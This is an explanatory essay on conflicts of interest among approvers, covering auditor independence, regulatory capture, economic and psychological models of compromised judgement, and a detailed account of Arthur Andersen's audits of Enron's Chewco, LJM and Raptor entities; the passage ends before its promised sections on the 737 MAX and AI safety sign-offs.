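# When approvers depend on those they approve: Arthur Andersen, the 737 MAX and AI safety sign-offs

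## What an approver is for and what can compromise one

An approver is a person or firm whose consent other people rely on before a product, a set of accounts or an action goes ahead. Accounting firms approve the yearly accounts of listed companies, engineers approve aircraft designs, and safety staff at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) approve new models for release. Often the approver depends on the party whose work it judges, because that party pays the fee or salary, chooses who does the checking, or decides what the checker sees. Accountants call this problem auditor independence, and political scientists study a related one, regulatory capture. Two well-known cases are the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Boeing employees' approval of the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),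 the US aviation safety regulator. Safety sign-offs by AI developers' own staff are a newer case.

### Three roles

An approval involves a producer, an approver and a relying party. The producer, which is also the approved party, makes the product or draws up the accounts. The approver examines that work and gives or withholds consent. The relying party, such as an investor, a passenger or a member of the public, trusts the approval without being able to check it.

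Accountants have formal names for the same three parties. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. It defines assurance as work in which the practitioner gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of people other than the responsible party. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), adds that an engagement meets the international framework only if it has at least one such outside user, so a report that only the producer reads is closer to advice.

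The relying party needs an approver because it has neither the access nor the skill to check for itself. A passenger cannot inspect an aircraft's wing, and a shareholder cannot count the stock in a company's warehouse. Even if shareholders could, it would be wasteful for a million of them to count the same boxes. The producer knows what is in the warehouse but has a strong incentive to describe it favorably, so one approver checks on everyone's behalf. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, gave this reasoning in 2000, when nearly half of American households had money in the stock market. According to the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, investors who doubt an auditor's independence will draw little confidence from its opinion and be far less likely to invest. The producer therefore benefits from approval too,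 which is why it is willing to pay for it. But approval gives the producer credibility only if outsiders believe the approver could have refused.

An approval is usually an opinion of a certain strength, seldom a guarantee. For what the IAASB calls reasonable assurance, the practitioner collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion on the matter itself. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement. A reader who takes a limited assurance report to mean that someone checked everything is relying on more than the approver offered.

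### Three arrangements

An outside auditor is a separate firm that a company pays to examine its accounts, and investors read the auditor's opinion.

The deputised employee works for the producer but approves on a regulator's behalf. In US aviation the main programme of this kind is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which companies issue certificates and carry out certain inspections for the FAA, according to its *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* page. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) rules, the company runs a unit of two or more people inside its own organisation, and must give them enough authority to do the work and protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. The FAA approves the unit's procedures manual and can reserve findings for itself, inspect at any time and for any reason,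 and suspend or end the authorisation for any reason. It also has the company's senior managers sign a memorandum stating that the company and its unit will act in the public interest in aviation safety. An engineer in such a unit (an authorized representative) thus answers both to the agency whose powers she exercises and to the company that pays her.

In an in-house sign-off, an employee approves something for the employer alone. The closest formal counterpart is internal audit, which the IAASB defines as a function that evaluates and improves an organisation's own governance, risk management and controls. These reviews are mainly for managers, but outsiders also rely on them when the company tells them that its product passed an internal review, or when they use the product assuming that someone inside has checked it.

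The IESBA, the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, holds that an accountant's ethical responsibilities do not depend on the legal form of the job. It notes that investors, creditors and the general public might rely on the work of accountants whom a company employs. It also lets these accountants promote their employer's position, so long as their statements are neither false nor misleading. That permission is sensible for someone who prepares accounts, but it fits poorly with the job of an approver, who must refuse when necessary.

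| Arrangement | Who pays the approver | For whom it decides | Who can take the role away | Who learns of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid outside auditor | The company under audit | Investors | That company | Investors, through the audit report |
| Deputised employee | The employer | The regulator | The employer (the job) or the regulator (the authority) | The employer, and the regulator if someone reports it |
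| In-house sign-off | The employer | The employer | The employer | Managers |

### Five ties

A tie is any link through which the approved party can reward, punish or steer its approver. There are five kinds to keep apart.

- Pay is any money that flows from the approved party to the approver: fees, salary, bonuses, or the prospect of further business. A house surveyor whose fee comes from the seller knows who will be ordering the next survey.
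- Appointment and removal is the power to choose the approver and to get rid of it. A football club that could pick the referee for its home games, and drop him after a bad one, would not need to pay him anything.
- Career and ownership covers the approver's hopes of a job or promotion with the approved party, and any shares in it. A planning officer who would like to work for the local developer next year has something to lose by refusing it a permit.
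- Checking one's own work arises when the approver, or a colleague, helped to make the thing that now needs approval. A writer who proofreads her own essay tends to read what she meant to type.
- Control of information is the approved party's power to decide what the approver sees, and when. A restaurant that knows the date of its hygiene inspection can scrub the kitchen the night before.

Checking one's own work can compromise an approver even when nobody applies pressure, and whatever the size of the fee. In the SEC's examples, an accountant who keeps a client's books must later audit those books, and one who valued a major asset at mid-year is less likely to question the figure at year-end.

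The IESBA classifies the same problems by how they affect the accountant. Its five categories are self-interest, self-review, advocacy (promoting the client's position until objectivity suffers), familiarity (growing too sympathetic after a long or close relationship) and intimidation. Self-interest corresponds to pay and to career and ownership, self-review corresponds to checking one's own work, and the power of removal makes intimidation possible. Familiarity can develop without either person having power over the other, so an approver with none of these ties may still go easy. Control of information has no category of its own, although the board does count undue reliance on individuals or organisations among the things that compromise objectivity. This tie is the easiest to overlook, because an incorruptible approver can still see only what someone chose to show.

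Hardly any approver is free of all five. Some commenters on the SEC's proposals argued that Congress had implicitly condoned such conflicts, because it knew that clients had always paid their auditors and still left audits to private firms instead of creating a corps of government auditors. The SEC replied that Congress had tolerated the minimum of conflict that comes with a paying client, which did not mean it approved everything above that minimum. The reply seems right, so the question is one of degree and depends on how many ties an approver has, how strong they are, and what counteracts them. The IESBA tells accountants to weigh the combined effect of several threats and then to remove the circumstances that create them, apply safeguards that reduce them to an acceptable level, or decline the work.

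### What a second signature adds

Adding a second approver is a popular safeguard that works well against honest mistakes, but how well it works against pressure depends on whom the second approver answers to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approver independently misses a certain fault 2% of the time, and that in 10% of cases the boss wants the approval so badly that no subordinate will object. One approver then lets the fault through in 11.8% of cases (the 10%, plus 2% of the remaining 90%). Two approvers under the same boss let it through in just over 10%, and even twenty could not bring the rate below 10%, because the pressure affects all of them at once. If the second approver has a different boss, whose moments of pressure come independently, both fail together in only about 1.4% of cases.

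Engineers call it a common-mode error when one cause disables several safeguards together. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, used the idea to explain why more guards might make a site less secure. He added two other mechanisms: social shirking, where each guard leaves the work to the others, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel well protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation of guards is weak evidence about accountants or engineers. Even for guards, Bunn points out in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments show only that the number needs careful thought, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. The invented figures are partly consistent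 with Bunn's view. Without pressure from the boss, a second signer cuts failures from 2% to 0.04%, so a second signature from someone under the same boss is worth having wherever the main danger is that people overlook things.

### Missing a fault and keeping quiet about one

An approver may give a bad approval because it missed a fault, or because it found the fault and said nothing. Anyone relying on the approval sees the same signature in both cases. The SEC wants auditors to have both "the capacity and the willingness" to decide objectively, even against the interests of the client's management or their own firm. The IESBA distinguishes competence from integrity more sharply. Competence means knowing the client's industry, designing suitable procedures and judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Integrity means following up inconsistent information and standing one's ground even when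 doing so may have adverse personal consequences.

Failing to find faults and failing to report them need different remedies. If an approver finds nine in ten serious faults but reports only half of those it finds, relying parties hear of 45%. Better training and tools that bring detection to 100% would raise that figure to 50%, whereas reporting every fault found would raise it to 90% without any improvement in detection. Control of information mostly prevents approvers from finding faults, while pay and the threat of removal have more effect on whether they report them. The two failures overlap when an approver who expects an unwelcome answer decides not to look very hard.

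An approver who cannot get enough evidence can still act honestly. If a qualified conclusion would not be sufficient, the IAASB's standard requires the practitioner to disclaim any conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw. An audit firm that withdraws loses a client, while a deputised or in-house employee who does so may lose their job.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An approver is independent in fact if they are free of bias, and independent in appearance if they have no ties that would make a reasonable outsider suspect bias. An approver can have either kind of independence without the other. A mother who referees her daughter's match may call every foul correctly, while a stranger with no connection to either team may be prejudiced.

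Appearance needs its own test because, as the SEC notes, outsiders can rarely observe objectivity directly, so investors rely on what they can see. An auditor fails the SEC's test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that the auditor is not capable of impartial judgement, so suspicions based on only some of the facts do not count. The IESBA's reasonable and informed third party is similar, and need not be an accountant but must know enough to evaluate the accountant's conclusions. Munter (2022), in a statement for the SEC, stresses that the Commission looks at all relationships between auditor and client, including those unrelated to the reports the company files.

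A rule about appearances will shut out some honest approvers and let in some biased ones. The SEC defends such a rule by saying that it wants both objective audits and public confidence that audits are objective, and that these goals overlap a great deal but are not identical. It quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an audit might lose all its value if investors came to see the auditor as the client's advocate.

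The SEC also judges a relationship by four guiding principles, which the Center for Audit Quality (2021) repeats for the profession: whether it gives auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, has auditors audit their own work, has them act as the client's management or employees, or makes them the client's advocates. A deputised employee or an in-house signer would fail the third, because they are employed by the company whose work they approve. The SEC wrote its principles for outside firms, so this doesn't breach them, but the case for approvers on the payroll has to rest on grounds other than independence, such as their knowledge of the product, their access to it, or a regulator's supervision.

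### Capture and bribery

An approver is captured when it serves the interest of the party it approves instead of the party relying on the approval. This can happen without bribery, in which someone pays for a decision and both sides know it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often equate capture with corruption, and they describe several routes to capture. One is the implicit bribe. Another is the threat of political or legal retaliation, which deters a regulator who wanted to do the right thing. A third is cultural capture, in which regulators who deal with an industry every day begin to think as it does, perhaps without being fully aware of it.

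Carpenter and Moss, writing about regulators, define capture more narrowly. Regulation must be consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Their definition would exclude an auditor who gradually adopted the client's views without anyone pressing for it, though an investor who relied on the audit would be just as badly off.

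They also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. The same distinction applies to approvers. An approver that is lenient on marginal cases but still stops the worst is worth keeping and repairing. One that stops nothing does harm, because people are less careful when they see its signature.

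Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it should offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate a shift away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Motive alone does not meet this standard, and a tie between approver and industry shows little more than motive. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission, because it would come to share the railroads' point of view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss argue that the letter, long quoted as evidence that the railroads controlled the commission, establishes only that one possibly self-interested observer expected the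 commission to favour the railroads.

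## How pay and career prospects bend an approver's judgement

Economists and psychologists disagree about how an approver's dependence leads to a bad approval. Economists think an approver who has found a fault chooses whether to report it by weighing what she would lose by reporting against what she might lose by staying silent. Psychologists doubt that most compromised approvers ever face that choice, because self-interest has already biased how they read the evidence. Heavier penalties should deter someone who would knowingly stay silent, but they may have little effect on someone who sincerely believes the accounts are in order.

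### What a client is worth

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined the quality of an audit as the chance, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is the chance of finding a breach times the chance of reporting it once found, and the prospect of future profit from the client lowers the chance of reporting. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) lists DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited.

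*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning about that profit. The first audit of a new client costs more than later ones, because the staff have to learn how the business works. Competing firms foresee the cheaper years ahead and bid a first-year fee below cost, a practice known as low-balling. The winner recovers its loss through later fees that exceed its costs. It earns that surplus only as long as it keeps that client, so the client can put pressure on it by threatening to change auditors.

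Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit firm makes $5 million a year in profit from a client that would normally stay for ten more years. At a discount rate of 8%, those profits are worth about $33.6 million today. If the firm finds a serious fault in the accounts and reports it, it loses the client with probability 0.6, so reporting costs it about $20.1 million on average. If it keeps quiet and someone later exposes the fault, lawsuits and departing clients cost it $400 million. Keeping quiet is more profitable if the chance of exposure is below 20.1/400, or about 5%. In general, keeping quiet is more profitable when p < qV/L, where p is the chance of exposure, q the chance that a report loses the client, V the present value of the client's future profit and L the loss on exposure.

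One partner runs the audit and decides what to tell the client, and her financial stakes differ from the firm's. Suppose losing this client would cost her $0.4 million a year in income, and exposure would cost her $5 million personally.

| (Invented figures) | The firm | The partner |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss if the client leaves | $5m | $0.4m |
| Value of ten such years at 8% | $33.6m | $2.7m |
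| Average cost of reporting | $20.1m | $1.6m |
| Loss on exposure | $400m | $5m |
| Silence pays if the chance of exposure is below | 5% | 32% |

If the chance of exposure is 15%, silence costs the firm $60 million on average, three times as much as reporting. For the partner, silence costs $0.75 million on average and reporting costs $1.6 million, so she does better by keeping quiet, at her firm's expense. If exposure takes ten years, a $5 million loss is worth only $2.3 million to her today, and her threshold for reporting rises to about a 70% chance of exposure.

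A firm's reputation may therefore do little to discipline the partner who signs. The firm could bring her threshold to its own 5% by raising her personal loss on exposure to $32 million, but few people could pay that much. It could get the same result by setting her pay so that losing the client cost her only about $62,000 a year, or by giving the final say to a colleague who earns nothing from that client.

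DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more independent than small ones because a firm that cheats for one client risks its income from all the others, which act as what she called a collateral bond. In the invented case, a firm with a hundred other clients of the same value would lose about $400 million if exposure drove away 12% of them. A firm with ten others would lose about $40 million at the same rate, and would profit from staying silent as long as the chance of exposure was below 50%. An employee who approves her own employer's work resembles an audit firm with a single client. She has no other clients to lose, so any restraint has to come from elsewhere, such as a professional licence, the law or her conscience.

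Simunic and Stein doubted the first step of this argument because nobody had yet shown that auditors face a significant learning curve. They also found it very unclear why a larger bond should make a firm better at discovering faults. But the conclusion can hold without a learning curve. The model in *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* produces both low-balling and lost independence from an informational advantage that the current auditor and its client gain over outsiders.

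### Paying for silence

DeAngelo's auditor fears losing something, but the party being approved can also offer the approver something. The economist Jean Tirole worked out what it takes to stop such a deal. His working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986) describes an organisation in which a principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent on the principal's behalf. In an audit, these are the investors, the company's managers and the auditor.

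The agent's output depends on his effort and on how favourable conditions are, and the principal can see neither. When conditions are good, the agent wants the principal to think they are bad, because he can then earn the same pay with less effort. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions and sometimes learns nothing. She cannot forge proof, but she can hide it and claim to have found nothing. If she hides proof that conditions are good, the agent gains and can share the gain with her.

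The principal prevents this by paying the supervisor at least as much for honesty as she would get from the deal. If the agent gains G from her silence and can pass money to her without loss, the principal must pay her at least G more for producing proof than for reporting that she found nothing. In later versions of the model, side payments can lose value because the two have to disguise them or risk discovery. If a fraction k of each payment's value reaches the supervisor, the extra reward must be at least kG. Suppose that hiding a fault is worth $10 million to a company's managers, and that the favours they can safely do for the auditor, such as a consulting contract or a later job, are worth 30 cents to the auditor for each dollar spent. Investors would then have to pay the auditor at least $3 million more for exposing the fault than for approving the accounts.

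An ordinary audit contract contains no such reward. Tirole's principal also sets the supervisor's pay, whereas the organisation under audit hires, pays and sometimes fires its auditor, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out. The party that wants silence therefore controls much of the auditor's reward. Investors, or regulators acting for them, have only indirect methods. They can reduce G, for instance by tying managers' bonuses less tightly to reported profit. Rules against selling consulting to an audit client, or moving quickly into a job there, aim to reduce k by closing the usual channels for favours.

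Favours add to the effect of threats. In the invented audit, a promise of extra consulting work worth $10 million to the firm would raise its threshold for silence from 5% to about 7.5%.

Tirole also concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication within the organisation. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, examined a supervisor whom the agent pays to stop looking. This deal is harder to detect because the supervisor has no evidence to hide. They found that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost, presumably because a reward for producing proof is enough to make her look. Where checking is slow and usually finds nothing, such a reward gives her much less reason to look.

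### Bias without intent

Tirole's supervisor knows what she is hiding. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, his testimony to the SEC in 2000, the management scholar Max Bazerman objected that regulators were defining the whole problem as intentional corruption of this kind. He thought the problem lay in ordinary errors of human judgement, so the obvious remedies for corruption, appeals to conscience and the threat of sanctions, would fail.

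Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe a process they call moral seduction, in which pressure to slant a conclusion builds up gradually and professionals are often unaware of how far it has compromised them. Suppose an auditor compares each year's accounts with the last set she accepted, and lets through anything that goes no more than 3% further in the company's favour. After ten years she could be accepting profits 34% too high, an overstatement she would have refused in a single year.

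Auditing makes this easier because accounting rules leave room for judgement and auditors seldom value anything from scratch. Instead, they decide whether to accept a figure the client proposes. People also think more readily of arguments for the side they are on. Once they have defended a position in public, they tend to change their private beliefs to match, to avoid seeing themselves as hypocrites.

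*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested these ideas in three experiments. The first used 139 working auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, with five years' experience on average. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a company paid $200 million for a struggling American football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million, then recorded $212 million of goodwill, an intangible asset. Half the auditors were told that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor who might buy into it. Those hired by the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

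An 8-point gap is modest, but the manipulation was also weak. It consisted of a sentence or so at the start of each case, with no fee, no client to meet and no career at stake. The participants also had reasons to be wary, since they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Some participants worked out their own figure before judging the company's, but the order made no difference, which gives little reason to expect that forming an independent view first will remove the bias.

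The other two experiments looked for the cause, using members of the public, mostly young adults. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents advised their principals, then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They were asked to be as impartial as they could, and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. In the second experiment, the private estimates averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' agents and $9.8 million among the buyers' agents.

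The agents knew that their roles had affected them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Sellers' agents admitted to less than a third of their actual bias. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

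Pay made surprisingly little difference to agents' private estimates. In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed $9, some a share of their principal's gains, and some a small fee plus whatever future business, up to $10, their principal chose to give them. Their private estimates did not differ significantly between the three schemes. Only 17% of the agents hoping for future business publicly endorsed their principal's valuation outright, against about half in the other groups, and two-thirds of the revisions they suggested were more extreme than the principal's own figure. In the third experiment every agent received a fixed fee, and sellers' agents still gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Chatting with their principals for a few minutes, rather than never meeting them, had no significant effect.

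These results are good evidence that taking a side distorts private judgement, but weaker evidence that pay doesn't. Each experiment had only 56 agents, split among six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The $10 involved is also far less than a partner's income. The agents were assigned to be advocates, which auditors are not supposed to be. Moore and colleagues regard the absence of any threat of punishment as perhaps the most serious limitation. They also concede that the agents may have kept their private figures slanted to be consistent with what they had said in public.

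They doubt that punishment would change much, because it is distant and uncertain while the client is close at hand. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore were similarly doubtful about the 2002 reforms that followed Enron. In an article that Management And Accounting Web summarises, they argued that making auditors disclose their conflicts of interest would not help investors, who cannot accurately allow for them, and might make the auditors more biased.

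### Reputation, lawsuits and professional norms

Many accountants and economists think that existing pressures keep auditors honest. They point to the loss side of DeAngelo's calculation, which grows with the size of the client. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, note that a lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual global revenue of any of the five firms that then dominated the industry. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, argues that the future profits that tempt a firm to please one client also give it a reason to protect its reputation, as long as its income comes from many clients.

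Reynolds and Francis tested whether the fear of losing a client or the fear of exposure is stronger. They looked at local offices, where staff feel the loss of a client in jobs and partners' pay. The largest client of each of the five firms accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales that the firm audited across the US, but the average client made up about 8% of the total at its local office. Of the 6,747 US companies in their sample for the 1996 financial year, 2,439 showed signs of financial distress. Auditors had warned that 224 of these might not survive another year, a warning that managers hate and that often leads them to change auditors. After controlling for factors such as the risk of bankruptcy, Reynolds and Francis found that the more a client mattered to the office, the more likely it was to get the warning. In the full sample, important clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting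 estimates that managers can use to make profits look better.

This is evidence against the idea that auditors go easy on their biggest clients, and Francis sent it to the SEC when the Commission was considering limits on consulting. It has two weaknesses as a defence of auditors in general. The design assumes that auditors judge their smaller clients objectively, so it cannot detect leniency shown equally to all clients. The design also estimates each client's importance from the logarithm of its sales, which shrinks the gap between a giant client and an average one.

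In *Auditing the Auditors*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Gunther and Moore (2002) argued that market forces had successfully disciplined ineffective auditors. They advised policymakers to avoid restrictions that needlessly raise the cost of audits in typical conditions. More recently, *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) supported this view, finding that audit opinions were extremely accurate and that material misstatements seemed to be getting rarer. It estimated the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements at about 2.5 basis points (0.025%) of the average market value in a year.

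That finding seems to conflict with another figure they quote. Inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee auditors of listed companies, found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, a rate that the board's chair called "unacceptably high". Both numbers can be right, because a careless audit still ends in an accurate opinion if the company's accounts are correct. The accuracy of opinions therefore reflects the honesty of companies as well as the vigilance of auditors. Restatements also reveal only the errors that eventually come out, so they miss any that an auditor successfully keeps quiet about.

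Professional norms are the third restraint. The ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires members to be free of conflicts of interest, and forbids them to "knowingly misrepresent facts" or subordinate their judgement to others. Because the code bans only knowing misrepresentation, an accountant with an unconscious bias can misrepresent facts without breaking that clause.

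Mark Nelson, an accounting scholar, replied to the psychologists that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's to defend a profitable arrangement. The industry's motives don't bear on whether Nelson was right. The point about risk is stronger, although it depends on how much a given reform costs and how well it works.

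### Telling calculation from bias

The reputation argument and the fear of losing a client are part of the same economic explanation. They differ in how much the approver stands to lose if a bad approval is exposed. Bias is a separate explanation and leads to different predictions.

A partner who decides to keep quiet out of self-interest knows that the accounts are wrong, and her emails or working papers may show it. If she is biased instead, she should privately believe what she signs. The agents in the laboratory fit the pattern of bias, since their private estimates stayed slanted even when they had a reason to be accurate.

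If approvers are lenient out of calculation, they should become less so when penalties or the chance of exposure rise, and they should pass even clear breaches of the rules if nobody is likely to look. Bias depends much less on the size of the penalty. It needs ambiguity, so it should shrink when the rules leave little to interpret. Leniency in ambiguous cases doesn't favour either explanation, because ambiguity also makes a deliberate cheat harder to convict.

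A partner's last year with a client offers a sharper test of the two accounts. If the economic account is right, she should be strictest in that final audit, because she has no future income from the client to protect. If the psychological account is right, she should see the company much as she did the year before, and any change should come with her successor. Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were tougher on clients that mattered more to them, which favours the economic account, since bias offers no obvious reason for this.

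Both can affect the same person, one after the other. An auditor may let small errors through in good faith for several years and then realise that the total is serious. Reporting it would then also expose her own earlier approvals. In the invented example, suppose that reporting now carries a 50% chance of the same $5 million personal loss. The average cost of reporting rises from $1.6 million to $4.1 million, so staying silent costs her less on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 82%.

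## Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron

Enron, based in Houston, ran pipelines and power plants and traded energy contracts. In 2001 it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, with more than 20,000 employees. Arthur Andersen, one of the five dominant accounting firms, approved its accounts year after year. Enron went bankrupt on December 2, 2001, less than two months after announcing large losses that its earlier accounts had concealed.

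Two investigations in 2002 uncovered much of the evidence about how that happened. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) traced the partnerships through which Enron hid debts and losses in *Report of Investigation*. They worked for Enron's board, which had a reason to spread the blame, and they could not compel anyone to testify. Andersen showed them only some of its working papers and did not let them interview the staff who knew the account. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which published *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), had subpoena power and gathered over a million pages. But its report focused on the directors, and David Duncan, the partner who ran the Enron audit, did not make himself available to explain his notes.

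### How Andersen depended on Enron

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000. According to the Senate subcommittee, roughly $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for other work, which had first exceeded the audit fees in 1999. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. If DeAngelo was right that large firms have reason to be strict because they could lose their other clients if caught being lenient, Andersen had reason to be strict with Enron.

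Enron mattered far more to Duncan, who had led the account since 1997. The Chicago Tribune reported in 2002 that Andersen's American managers had pressed audit partners to sell twice as much other work as auditing, under a programme called 2X. Enron paid $27 million for other work and $25 million for auditing, about half the target ratio.

Andersen also audited work it had done itself. From the mid-1990s it ran Enron's internal audit while judging the company's controls as the outside auditor, which Enron called an "integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, saw Andersen's help in designing the most complex deals from the start as a significant benefit. Another director, Lord Wakeham, had worried that Andersen might be too close to management, but most directors had not. Between 1997 and 2001 Enron paid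 Andersen $5.7 million for work on the off-the-books partnerships alone, and Andersen's auditors then had to decide whether the resulting accounts were right.

Several Enron executives had also worked at Andersen. They included Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, who had worked on the Enron audit; Jeffrey McMahon, treasurer until 2000; and Sherron Watkins, the vice-president who later warned about the accounts. Andersen auditors who argued with Causey were dealing with a former colleague, and his job showed them that a good relationship with Enron could lead to a position there.

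The board's audit committee formally oversaw Andersen, but its members dealt with the firm only at meetings, and none had ever telephoned it. Andersen dealt day to day with the managers whose figures it audited. A senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, because "they would not last very long if they did that".

### Chewco and the 3% rule

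Enron was buying assets that would take years to make money. Borrowing openly to pay for them would have endangered the credit rating that its trading business needed, so it put many of them into special purpose entities, companies or partnerships set up for one narrow job. Enron could leave an entity's debts off its balance sheet if an owner independent of Enron controlled the entity, invested at least 3% of its capital and kept that money at risk throughout. SEC staff regarded 3% as the minimum, and some entities needed more.

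The first important case began with a partnership called JEDI, which Enron set up in 1993 with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Each put in $250 million, Enron in its own shares and CalPERS in cash. They controlled JEDI jointly, so its debts stayed off Enron's books. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a larger partnership and agreed to buy CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless a new outside partner replaced CalPERS, Enron would have to add JEDI's debts to its own.

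Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group and later became chief financial officer, proposed a replacement called Chewco. He wanted to manage it himself, but lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders. Michael Kopper, a subordinate too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, managed it instead. Chewco bought the JEDI stake in November with bank loans that Enron guaranteed. It had no outside equity yet, but its organisers planned to raise some by the end of the year.

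They found no one. Powers and colleagues reconstructed the funding they settled on in December:

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount | Who stood to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays Bank loan | $240 million | Enron, as guarantor |
| Advance from JEDI | $132 million | JEDI, the partnership Chewco was joining |
| "Equity" that Barclays financed | $11.4 million | Barclays, except for $6.6 million that cash secured |
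| Kopper's own investment | $0.125 million | Kopper and the partner to whom he gave a share |

The last two rows add up to about 3% of the total, as the rule required. Barclays had lent the $11.4 million to two shell companies that owned most of Chewco. The contracts avoided the word "loan" and provided for "yield" instead of interest, so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan and Enron could treat it as equity. Such arrangements were not unusual at the time. Barclays then insisted on collateral, so on December 30, 1997, JEDI wired Barclays $6.6 million of the $16.6 million that it owed Chewco from a recent asset sale.

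Because a cash deposit protected part of the equity, only about $4.9 million of it, or 1.3% of Chewco's capital, was at risk. Chewco therefore failed the test, which meant JEDI failed too. Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001. The corrections for the two partnerships cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million, about 15% of the total, and added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt for each of those years.

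Andersen charged $80,000 for reviewing Chewco in 1997. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm knew the $11.4 million came from a large financial institution but did not know about the collateral. Andersen's working papers show that the firm knew of the $16.6 million payment and traced cash payments in JEDI's records. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove Berardino's account.

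If he was right, Andersen failed to find the fault in Chewco, and Enron's control of information made that failure more likely. When Enron bought Chewco out in 2001, the contract described a $5.7 million item as "breakage costs", and there is some evidence that its drafters chose the vague label because Andersen was less likely to notice it. But it is odd for a bank to supply nearly all of an entity's equity, and Andersen could easily have asked Barclays what secured its money.

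### LJM and the Raptors

In 1999 Enron's directors allowed Fastow, by then chief financial officer, to run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with the company. He made more than $30 million from them. Enron used the partnerships partly to get assets off its books near the end of a quarter. It bought back five of the seven assets it sold them in the second half of 1999, some within three months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when an asset seemed to have lost value.

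Enron also used special purpose entities to hide losses on shares it owned in other companies. It had to report a loss whenever the price of those shares fell. In a real hedge, an outsider promises, for a fee, to cover such losses. Enron instead signed contracts of this kind with four entities called the Raptors, which it had largely funded itself, three of them with its own shares or rights to its shares. LJM2 invested $30 million in each Raptor to satisfy the 3% rule, but received about $40 million back from each within six months, before that Raptor began hedging. After that, the Raptors could cover Enron's losses only with assets that came from Enron.

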